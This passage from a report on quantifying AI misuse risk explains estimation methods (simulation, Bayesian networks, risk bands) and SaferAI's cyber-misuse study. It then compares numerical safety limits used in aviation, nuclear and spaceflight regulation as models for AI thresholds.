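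Some dependence between factors lowers the mean. Companies spend more on defending against an attack as losses from it grow, so a high number of attempts may go with a lower success rate. An assessor who does not know which effect is stronger can calculate the result under several correlations, as in the table, and report how much it changes.

Dependence affects the mean of a product but not the mean of a sum. An assessor can therefore add up the expected harm from several scenarios without knowing how they relate, as long as they do not overlap. The range of the total, however, does depend on how they relate. For example, if all the scenarios assume that models are good at programming, they may all turn out worse than expected at the same time.

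Another mistake is double counting, where the same consideration enters two factors. Suppose the assessor asks experts how much Model C will raise the yearly chance of an epidemic. The experts know that the model may lack the capability, so they reduce their answer from 0.5 percentage points to 0.04. If the assessor then multiplies by the 8.3% probability that the model has the capability, the same doubt is counted twice, and the estimate falls from 830 deaths a year to about 70. To avoid this, the assessor has to ask the experts to assume that the model has the capability.

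*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* avoids counting the same factor twice in its ransomware estimate. About 30% of victims pay the ransom, and the paper uses this share to calculate the average damage per successful attack, so it leaves the share out of the probability of success. Including it in both places would have cut the baseline from $102 million a year to about $31 million. The paper also leaves out the step of evading the victim's defences, because a failure there would already be counted as a failure in another step.

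### Simulation

The most common way to carry uncertainty through a calculation is *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the results form a distribution that gives the mean, the median and the chance of exceeding any given amount. The method works with distributions of any shape and needs no formula for the answer.

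A simulation that draws each factor separately treats the factors as independent, and its output does not show if any dependence has been left out. The assessor can include dependence by drawing correlated values, for instance with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions and sets how strongly the factors move together. The assessor still has to estimate that strength, usually with little data.

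Simulated means are also unstable when the result has a long tail. In the three-factor example, the highest 1% of results account for 54% of the mean if the factors are independent and 86% if they have a correlation of 0.5. In a run of 1,000 draws, about ten draws would therefore contribute most of the mean, so a second run could give a very different mean but nearly the same median.

A simulated range can describe either the assessor's doubt about the average or how much harm varies from year to year. For Model C, the possible averages are zero and 10,000 deaths a year, while the possible tolls in a given year are zero and some number in the millions. Analysts can separate the two with nested simulations, in which an outer loop draws the uncertain averages and an inner loop draws what happens in each year. Murray and colleagues use a single loop, so their ranges cover only doubt about the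 average.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* handles shared causes by including them. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones it influences, and each quantity has a probability for every combination of values its direct causes can take. A network for a cyberattack could include the attacker's skill, with arrows to each step of the attack. Given the attacker's skill, the steps can be treated as independent without error, because skill was the reason they were correlated.

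A network can also update its probabilities on new evidence, which a plain simulation does not do. Suppose that public reports of attempted misuse would appear in 30% of years if Model C had the capability and in 10% of years if it did not. After a year with such reports, the network raises the probability of the capability from 8.3% to 21%, and expected deaths rise from 830 to about 2,100 a year. Jackson and colleagues count this ability to combine test results, expert testing and real incidents as one of two main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI, along with showing which steps depend on which.

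Murray and colleagues considered several alternatives before choosing a network. Fault and event trees are easy to follow but deal poorly with shared causes. Attack graphs, which map an intruder's possible paths through a system, become unmanageable when large. Models that track a system from state to state over time require many numbers that nobody has observed. They kept parts of the trees inside their network. In some places an attacker must complete every step, in others any one of several routes is enough, and in others the attacker can try only one route.

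The drawback of a Bayesian network is the number of probabilities it needs. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes. Jackson and colleagues mention the computing involved and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts. In practice, people simplify. SaferAI's network makes the chance of each step depend only on the step before it and on the AI model's test score. This is enough to calculate the success rate of the whole attack if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones, but not to answer most other questions about how the steps relate. The network also has no common node for attacker skill and no link from the success rate to the number of attackers. Using a Bayesian network therefore doesn't guarantee that an estimate accounts for the dependence that matters most.

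### Bands

Wisakanto and colleagues sort each scenario into bands of likelihood and severity instead of multiplying exact values. Their nine likelihood levels run from 0, for a chance below one in a trillion, to 8, for a chance between one in ten and one in two. Their six severity levels run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If a scenario could end in several ways, the assessor can assign it several pairs.

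Assessors still break a scenario into steps and consider how each step affects the next, but they do not need to defend a distribution for every number. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather cover many risks roughly than a few in detail, even if that gives only "a mediocre answer to the right question."

The bands lose much of the information needed to compare two models. Suppose a likelihood band runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and a severity band from 1 million to 10 million deaths. Expected deaths in that cell of the table can range from 100 to 10,000 a year. Model C's 830 is in this range, and a model with ten times the expected deaths could receive the same risk level.

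The final report card takes the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, and then the highest overall, rather than adding the levels, so ten scenarios at level 6 produce the same overall result as one. Wisakanto and colleagues do this because an average would let minor risks dilute a serious one. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the highest estimate stands. Both rules make sense for a warning system, but they mean that the result is not an expected value and cannot be compared with a limit in deaths per year. An assessor could still make a rough total from the tool's count of scenarios in each cell.

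### SaferAI's six steps

The most complete attempt to put simulation and Bayesian networks to use for AI is the method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps of the attack and the damage per success.
3. Estimate each of these without AI.
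4. Choose a benchmark that says something about how much AI could change each one.
5. Ask experts how each number would change as a model solves harder tasks on that benchmark.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and simulate the total.

Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where attackers tend to fail. But each extra step gives the researchers another chance to miss a route, and experts may picture a different attack for each step, in which case the combined figure wouldn't describe any real attack. So the researchers stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and they drop any step that an attacker could fail and still succeed overall.

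In the third step, a cyber expert reviews each baseline. The researchers tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was attentive, but a test with one person and three errors is too small to show how small an error would have to be to go unnoticed.

In the sixth step, the computer picks one expert at random for each draw and takes every factor from that expert's answers. If one expert thinks AI helps attackers a great deal at every stage, that expert's high values are multiplied with each other rather than with a sceptic's low ones. This captures one common source of dependence between the factors, the expert's overall outlook, without anyone having to choose a correlation.

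### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. The last column shows how expected harm changes when attackers use the AI of late 2025 without restrictions.

| Scenario | Attackers | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | amateurs | up, the largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion | one to three people | up |
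| Theft and sale of passwords | one to three people | up |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | gang of about ten | up |
| Ransomware against small firms | gang of about ten | up |
| Ransomware against large firms | gang of about ten | down |
| Sabotage of a smaller power utility | leading cyber institutions | up |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | leading cyber institutions | up |
| Espionage against an arms maker | top unit of a leading state | down |

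The researchers describe the baseline for ransomware against small firms in the most detail. They estimate that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year. The evidence for these inputs is thin. To get ten gangs, the researchers started from an estimate of 700 ransomware affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with rented software, and multiplied by four uncertain shares. They consider anywhere from one to 40 gangs plausible. Three ways of estimating attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200.

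The study also checks its result against a published figure of $813 million in global ransom payments for 2024. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the people in these gangs, the total would be about $600 million a year. This is fairly close, but the check reuses the study's own assumption about the number of ransomware criminals.

### From a test score to a number

The researchers looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or had another AI model do the marking. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so for phishing the experts had to infer a model's ability to deceive people from its ability to find flaws.

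The method assumes that models solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, which real models don't always do. The researchers' best BountyBench result was from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five tasks. They ranked the benchmark's tasks from 1, the easiest, to 47. The agent had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect. An error here affects every factor that uses the benchmark, so it is another source of dependence between the factors.

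### The experts, human and simulated

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors, and then revised them after an online discussion led by superforecasters. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them.

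The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This is partly because probabilities are capped at 100% and quantities are not. Ideally, experts whose estimates were further from the group's average would also give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every task.

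The remaining eight scenarios would have taken the panel months, so the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. These simulated experts also estimated the scenario that the panel had done. The panel expected AI to raise the total by much more than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as much, and it is unclear whose estimates are closer to the truth.

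### What the study found

The study gives ranges for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, based on the simulated experts' answers and 100,000 draws. "Saturated" means a hypothetical model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | AI of late 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
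| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Losses per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million estimate with AI can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. The same mismatch makes it look as if AI cut the success rate from 6.4% to 1.6%. The mean estimated loss in this scenario was higher with AI than without it.

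The most likely value is also a poor substitute for expected harm. If the simulated losses are roughly lognormal, the mean is about $450 million a year for the AI of late 2025 and $780 million for a saturated model, both about four times the most likely value. In late 2025, the best models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Models have improved so much since then that the saturated column is probably the better guide to models in late 2026.

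The ranges in the two columns overlap almost completely, but the effect of better AI is less uncertain than this suggests. Much of the uncertainty, such as how many gangs exist, applies equally to both columns. To find the range for marginal risk, an assessor should calculate losses with and without the better model in each draw, using the same values for the shared factors, and then look at the spread of the differences.

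No single factor explains most of the rise across the nine scenarios. Because the factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to measure each one's share of the rise. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their success rate by half, losses would triple, and the number of attackers would account for 63% of the rise. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. The reasons given in the simulated experts' responses were that attackers lack the infrastructure for many more attacks and that more attacks would raise their risk of arrest.

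The apparent reduction in harm from AI in two of the scenarios is probably at least partly a statistical effect. The simulated experts suggested that the AI of late 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. Narrowing a lognormal factor's range from ten times either way to three times lowers its mean by 53%, even if the best guess stays the same. With three such factors, the mean of the product falls almost tenfold, so a change in how confidently experts answer can look like a change in risk.

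Other features of the study probably make its totals too low. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about average damage, not the size of the rare worst attacks. Murray and colleagues expect this to underestimate harm when damage is heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling extreme events separately. In the other direction, the study inflates its totals by assuming that defenders do not improve and that attackers get full use of the AI model despite any safeguards. An assessor could account for safeguards by adding a factor, as in the Model C example. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they consider more useful for showing which risks are larger and where AI changes them.

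The study's network starts from a model's test score, but an assessor who is unsure how capable the model is could enter a probability for each capability level instead. If a new model has a 70% probability of being at the level of late 2025 and a 30% probability of being at the saturated level, the approximate means above give expected losses of about $550 million a year from ransomware against small firms.

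## How nuclear and aviation safety set their limits

A regulator who reads that Model C adds 830 expected deaths a year still needs a limit to compare that figure with. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical limits for decades, and Koessler and colleagues cite examples from both industries when they discuss thresholds for AI. The best-known limits are one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. The aviation limit covers one kind of failure in one type of aircraft, and the nuclear limit covers damage inside a reactor, which may never harm anyone outside it, so neither is a limit on expected deaths.

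### One failure per billion flight hours

The aviation limit began with Concorde. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics and electrics. They concluded that system hazards on Concorde should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

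A manufacturer could check this only by analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. When they wrote the Concorde requirements into their general rules, they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 *catastrophic failure conditions* and gave each an equal share of the total:

1 in 1 million × 1/10 (share due to systems) × 1/100 (share of each failure condition) = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

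A failure condition is a state such as the loss of all hydraulic power, regardless of which faults caused it. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Dividing the risk budget this way lets the engineers who design the hydraulics check their own share without waiting for anyone else's results. But the total holds only if the regulators' assumed count of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is about right. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the budgeted risk.

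The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. Koessler and colleagues describe it as the limit on the probability of failure conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing, which a reader could take to mean all of them together. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet over the 30 years. If there are 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents is nine.

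The FAA adopted the British values in 1982 and has kept them since. Its guidance has a limit for each class of failure condition:

| Class | Example of the effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
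| Catastrophic | two or more deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The limits tighten sharply with severity up to the last row but don't tighten further within it, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 300.

### Why a low number is not enough

An aircraft maker cannot win approval with a calculation alone. In *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the paragraphs that follow it, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The American rule has the same two requirements. A part whose failure would bring down the aircraft is therefore normally unacceptable, even if its maker calculates that it fails once in 10 billion hours.

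Very small probabilities usually come from multiplying larger ones. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit of 1 in a billion. But if one in every 1,000 failures of one system also disables the other, perhaps because their pipes run side by side, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. That is ten times the limit, but an engineer who overlooked the shared cause would approve the design.

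Regulators deal with this partly by rejecting some calculations. For failures that could make the wings or control surfaces vibrate destructively, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* lists combinations, including the loss of two hydraulic or two electrical systems, that the agency does not normally accept as extremely improbable, whatever their calculated probability. EASA also has a rule for catastrophes that require two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The hidden failures that could combine with a given visible one may have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Without this rule, a manufacturer could meet the overall limit with a backup that is broken on one flight in ten, as long as the main system almost never failed.

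Some risks have no usable probability. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. It also exempts emergency exits and similar equipment from the numerical rule, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead. In 1998, a working group worried that methods suited to simpler systems might not cover highly integrated, software-based ones. The FAA and manufacturers have since added to the failure analysis checks on how engineers develop such systems, to find errors in the requirements and design.

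When important data can't be validated, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design, or evidence that the conclusion would hold even if the data were wrong. It also accepts that a calculated probability of up to three times the catastrophic limit can count as "on the order of" one in a billion. If manufacturers used that full allowance for every failure condition, the total would be three times the original budget, although the guidance still requires them to justify their assumptions.

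The binding American regulation uses the words "extremely improbable", and the figure of one in a billion appears only in guidance that does not have the force of law. A manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance. In Europe, EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2023/021/R* (2023), which issued the latest edition of the requirements for large aircraft, describes even the certification specifications as non-binding technical standards. They still matter in practice because EASA uses them to establish the requirements a new aircraft must meet.

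The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient if service records suggest that the failure can happen. It says that its probability values are not goals for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed to meet both these values and the rules against single failures have proved acceptably safe in service.

### A thousandth of the risks people already face

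Nuclear regulators in the United States began with the risk to people who live near a plant. For decades they had judged reactors safe enough without stating how much risk remained. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals, and the NRC adopted a final version in 1986 after a two-year trial. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the history.

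The policy has two goals in words. Nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health because of a nuclear plant. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives indicate whether plants meet these goals:

| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
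| People considered | average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | population within 10 miles of the plant |
| Cause | reactor accidents | operation of the plant |
| Compared with | all other fatal accidents | all other causes of cancer death |
| Limit | 0.1% of that risk | 0.1% of that risk |
| Approximate yearly probability | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The probabilities in the last row come from industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications. They imply that in a given year an average American has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer.

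The NRC chose 0.1% by judgment, not from data. It considered the share small enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a higher share would not necessarily be significant. Comparing reactor risk with the risk of ordinary accidents makes the limit easy to explain, since nearly everyone accepts the latter to some degree. But it also means that if road deaths halved, the permitted risk from reactors would fall too, though reactors would be no more dangerous.

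Both objectives limit *individual risk*, the yearly probability that the hazard kills a given person. The cancer objective mentions a population, but the advisory committee pointed out that it does not depend on how many people live near the plant. At its limit of 1 in 500,000, the objective would allow an average of one cancer death every 500 years around a plant with 1,000 people nearby, and two a year around a plant with a million.

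The average risk also depends on the area chosen. The NRC first proposed averaging the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, but reduced this to 10 miles because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within that distance. Over the larger area, the many people at little risk would have lowered the average, even if a few faced a much higher risk.

The objectives cover only deaths and set no limit on land contamination, although the Chernobyl accident had shown how large that loss could be. In 2000, NRC staff considered adding a goal for contamination but advised against a numerical one because the tools for predicting it were too weak. The Fukushima accident in 2011 raised the issue again, and in 2013 the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance but still set no separate limit.

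### From deaths to damaged reactor cores

Checking the health objectives directly requires an engineer to predict how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it and how fast people evacuate. The NRC therefore uses limits on earlier steps of the accident, which are easier to estimate:

| Event | Limit per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
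| Large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate effectively | 1 in 100,000 |

The core-damage limit allows one core-damage accident per century in a country with 100 reactors, twice the rate that Rasmussen's team estimated. The release limit is ten times lower, which matches another NRC benchmark that the building around the reactor should contain at least nine in ten core-damage accidents. With both limits, a designer can't rely entirely on preventing accidents or entirely on containing them.

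The NRC took the figure of 1 in 100,000 from existing plant studies, as the release frequency that would keep the risk of prompt death within its objective without undue caution. The two numbers agree if the average person within a mile has a 5% chance of dying when such a release happens:

1 in 100,000 × 5% = 1 in 2 million

An earlier attempt at a limit of this kind failed. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. NRC staff spent several years looking for a definition. In 1993, they concluded that any definition would make the one-in-a-million limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop looking.

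The advisory committee also supported dividing the nuclear budget so that no single major issue or accident would account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. Under this rule, an engineer who finds one accident sequence with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 would have to deal with it even if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. Because the rule only caps the largest share, nobody has to guess the number of sources, as they do when fixing equal shares in advance for the aviation budget.

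### Small increases at existing plants

Plant owners often want to change something after the NRC has licensed a reactor, for example to test a backup pump less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how they can use a risk assessment to support such a request. The NRC issued Revision 3 of the guide in January 2018. Whether an increase is acceptable depends on its size and on the risk the plant already has:

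| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Plant's total below 1 in 10,000 | Plant's total above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | normally acceptable | acceptable unless the total is considerably higher |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | acceptable | not normally acceptable |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | not normally acceptable | not normally acceptable |

The guide has a similar set of limits for large early releases, each ten times lower. "Acceptable" here means only that the NRC will consider the request. The owner must also show that the plant keeps its safety margins and independent layers of protection.

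Suppose the operators of two nuclear plants each propose a change that would add 1 in 200,000 to the yearly chance of core damage. The first plant's total yearly chance is 1 in 20,000, so the NRC can consider the change. The second plant's total is 1 in 5,000, so its operator would normally have to find a safer alternative. A limit on increases alone would treat the two plants identically, while the safer plant could double its risk in one step if only totals were limited.

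In the 1997 draft, NRC staff expected plants above the core-damage limit to propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same. Later that year, the NRC (1997) discussed permitting very small increases even at those plants. The same staff paper repeats the principle that both the increases and "their cumulative effect" must be small. Limiting the cumulative effect prevents the kind of gradual drift described earlier for the series of five AI models.

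### How firmly the nuclear limits bind

A reactor does not have to meet any of these American numbers to get a licence. NRC staff later wrote that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced many regulatory decisions. Plant owners must comply with the NRC's detailed requirements for design, construction and operation. The NRC uses the safety goals mainly to judge whether those requirements are strict enough for reactors as a group, and whether a proposed new requirement would improve safety enough to justify its cost.

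In 1990, the NRC judged the results of plant studies too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, although a sample of them suggested that reactors were already safer than the health objectives required. The NRC compares mean risk estimates with the objectives. Greater uncertainty usually raises the mean, so an owner who knows less about a plant tends to get a worse result. Even when means are used, the 1986 policy calls for an understanding of the main uncertainties and for engineering arguments to support the calculated figures.

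The NRC may change how it uses its goals. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations under an executive order.

### Two British limits and the region between them

British nuclear regulation sets two thresholds for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in 1 million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

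"Reasonably practicable" has had a fairly settled meaning in Britain since a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An operator has to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it, which is 0.01 expected deaths a year. A filter that halves the risk for 40 years would prevent 0.2 expected deaths. If preventing one death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator clearly has to install a £300,000 filter, and probably a £600,000 one, since its cost is only 1.5 times the benefit. The operator can refuse to install a £40 million filter, because its cost is 100 times the benefit.

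Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The two numbers are guidance for inspectors, so an operator whose plant is below 1 in 1 million still has the duty, although inspectors will rarely press for further reductions. The upper British limit is 200 times the NRC's objective for prompt deaths, but comparing them is misleading because the British limit is the worst risk a regulator would normally tolerate, while the NRC's objective is a goal.

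The NRC nearly adopted the same structure. In 1980, its advisory committee proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each kind of risk, and wanted operators to reduce risk further as long as the cost was reasonable. It suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. The NRC included "as low as reasonably achievable" in its 1982 draft but removed the phrase from the goal for society the next year. It also decided that, during the trial period, a plant that met all the numerical objectives needed no further cost-benefit analysis.

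The British approach gives operators a reason to make cheap improvements even at a fairly safe plant. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on negotiation over costs, and on how disproportionate a cost must be to count as "grossly disproportionate". A single limit is easier to check, but gives an operator whose risk is just below it no reason to reduce that risk further.

### Accidents that kill many people

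Limits on individual risk do not distinguish many small accidents from one large one. Suppose each of 100 people near a factory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it in a given year. The factory might kill one person every 1,000 years, or all 100 together every 100,000 years. Individual risk and the expected number of deaths (0.001 a year) are the same in both cases. *Societal risk*, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least a stated number of people, is different.

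Regulators and engineers plot societal risk as a *frequency–fatality curve*. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart, and a plant meets the limit if its whole curve lies below the line.

The British targets set two levels for the yearly risk that a nuclear site has an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 and the lower is 1 in 10 million. If the risk falls between them, the operator has to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable, as with individual risk.

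The Netherlands long used a full line for hazardous industrial sites. Accidents that kill at least ten people were to happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths:

F(N) = 0.001 / N², for N of 10 or more

A regulator who cared only about expected deaths might instead set the allowed frequency in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. The table compares the two lines from the same starting point.

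| Deaths, at least | Proportional line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Under the Dutch line, an accident that kills 1,000 people has to be 10,000 times rarer than one that kills ten, although it kills only 100 times as many. Dutch authorities treated the line as a guide and could accept a higher risk if they justified it. Their limit on individual risk for new housing near such sites, 1 in 1 million a year, was binding.

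The slope also determines whether the line limits expected deaths. A site exactly on the proportional line has 0.00023 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people, the same number from those that kill 100 to 1,000, and the same for each further factor of ten. As with the earlier Pareto distribution when α is 1, the total has no upper bound unless the regulator also sets a maximum accident size. On the Dutch line, each range adds a tenth as much as the one before it, so the total cannot exceed 0.0002 expected deaths a year.

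Whether large accidents deserve this extra weight is a matter of values. The argument for it is that an accident with 1,000 deaths can do damage that 1,000 accidents with one death each do not, such as destroying a community or public trust in an industry. Against it, one can argue that a death in a large accident is no worse for the victim, and that money spent on preventing one rare disaster might save more lives elsewhere. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild extra weight, which in effect raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power 1.2, so that 1,000 early deaths would have counted as about 4,000 deaths.

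The level of a line can be even more contentious than its slope. In 1981, two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic offered a choice of limit lines. For accidents expected once in 10,000 reactor-years, a policy they called "balanced" permitted 100 later deaths from cancer, and one they called "emphasized" permitted 0.1. No one could choose between these limits, a thousandfold apart, by engineering calculation. The NRC has never adopted a numerical limit on societal risk, only its goal that nuclear power should compare well with other sources of electricity.

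### Expected casualties from a rocket launch

The clearest example of a limit on expected harm comes from spaceflight. Under the FAA's launch rules of 2020, the expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one in 10,000. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The operator divides the flight into possible failures, estimates the probability of each and the casualties that the debris, explosion or toxic gas would cause on average, and adds up the products. A rocket with a 2% chance of failing over an area where the debris would cause 0.005 casualties on average is exactly at the limit:

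0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001

Because this limit applies to an expected value, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty counts the same as a 1 in 1 million chance of 100. A separate limit caps the risk to any one member of the public at 1 in 1 million per launch, so an operator cannot meet the total limit by concentrating the risk on a few people.

Unlike the NRC's goals, this limit is binding. An operator has to show that it meets the limit to get a licence, unless the FAA grants a waiver. But the limit applies to each launch separately, so the expected yearly total rises with the number of launches, even if every operator complies. At 200 launches a year, all at the limit, the expected total would be 0.02 public casualties a year, or one every 50 years. At 2,000 launches a year, it would be one every five years.

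Until 2016, the FAA allowed 0.00003 expected casualties separately for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and explosion. The single limit that replaced these is slightly higher than their sum. It also lets an operator with very little toxic fuel accept more risk from debris than the separate limits did.

Nuclear experts had considered limits of the same kind. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed that 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity should cause fewer than 0.1 expected deaths a year. The advisory committee had suggested a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths, and an upper limit of ten, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more than a 1,000-megawatt plant can produce in a year. The committee compared these figures with the 10 to 200 deaths it expected pollution from a coal plant with the same output to cause. The NRC adopted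 neither proposal.

### The evidence and licensing behind the limits

A regulator can use limits this low because each estimate applies to a specific design. The FAA certifies an aircraft design, and a probability holds only for aircraft built to that design and operated and maintained by approved procedures. A manufacturer that changes a system has to reassess its safety. Engineers can draw on the service records of identical or similar parts, and when they have to make cautious assumptions about a new system, data from its first years in service can show whether the caution was necessary.

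The NRC endorses a detailed standard from two American engineering societies and uses it to decide whether a reactor's risk assessment is an acceptable basis for decisions. An operator also needs a licence before starting a reactor, so the regulator can examine the design and the risk assessment and refuse permission before the reactor runs.

Even with these advantages, the NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 policy because there was "no basis for measuring risk". It relied on security measures to keep the danger very low. The best-known nuclear limits therefore cover equipment failures, human error and natural hazards, but not deliberate attacks, which are the main subject of misuse estimates for AI.

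## Comparing an AI estimate with a limit

Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, the regulator compares a launch applicant's numerical risk estimates with a framework and considers both individual and societal risk. An AI regulator could treat Model C's 830 expected deaths a year the same way. The result would depend heavily on the limit, because Model C easily meets one British limit and exceeds another by a factor of about 40.

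### Before the comparison

Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the estimate. A developer that already knows its model is estimated to add 830 deaths a year can easily find reasons for a limit of 1,000. Koessler and colleagues expect limits set in advance to prevent such motivated reasoning. The only figure needed beforehand is the baseline, because nobody can sensibly limit an increase in cybercrime without knowing roughly how much there already is. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a fixed limit gives the company a new reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for any one person to manipulate the total.

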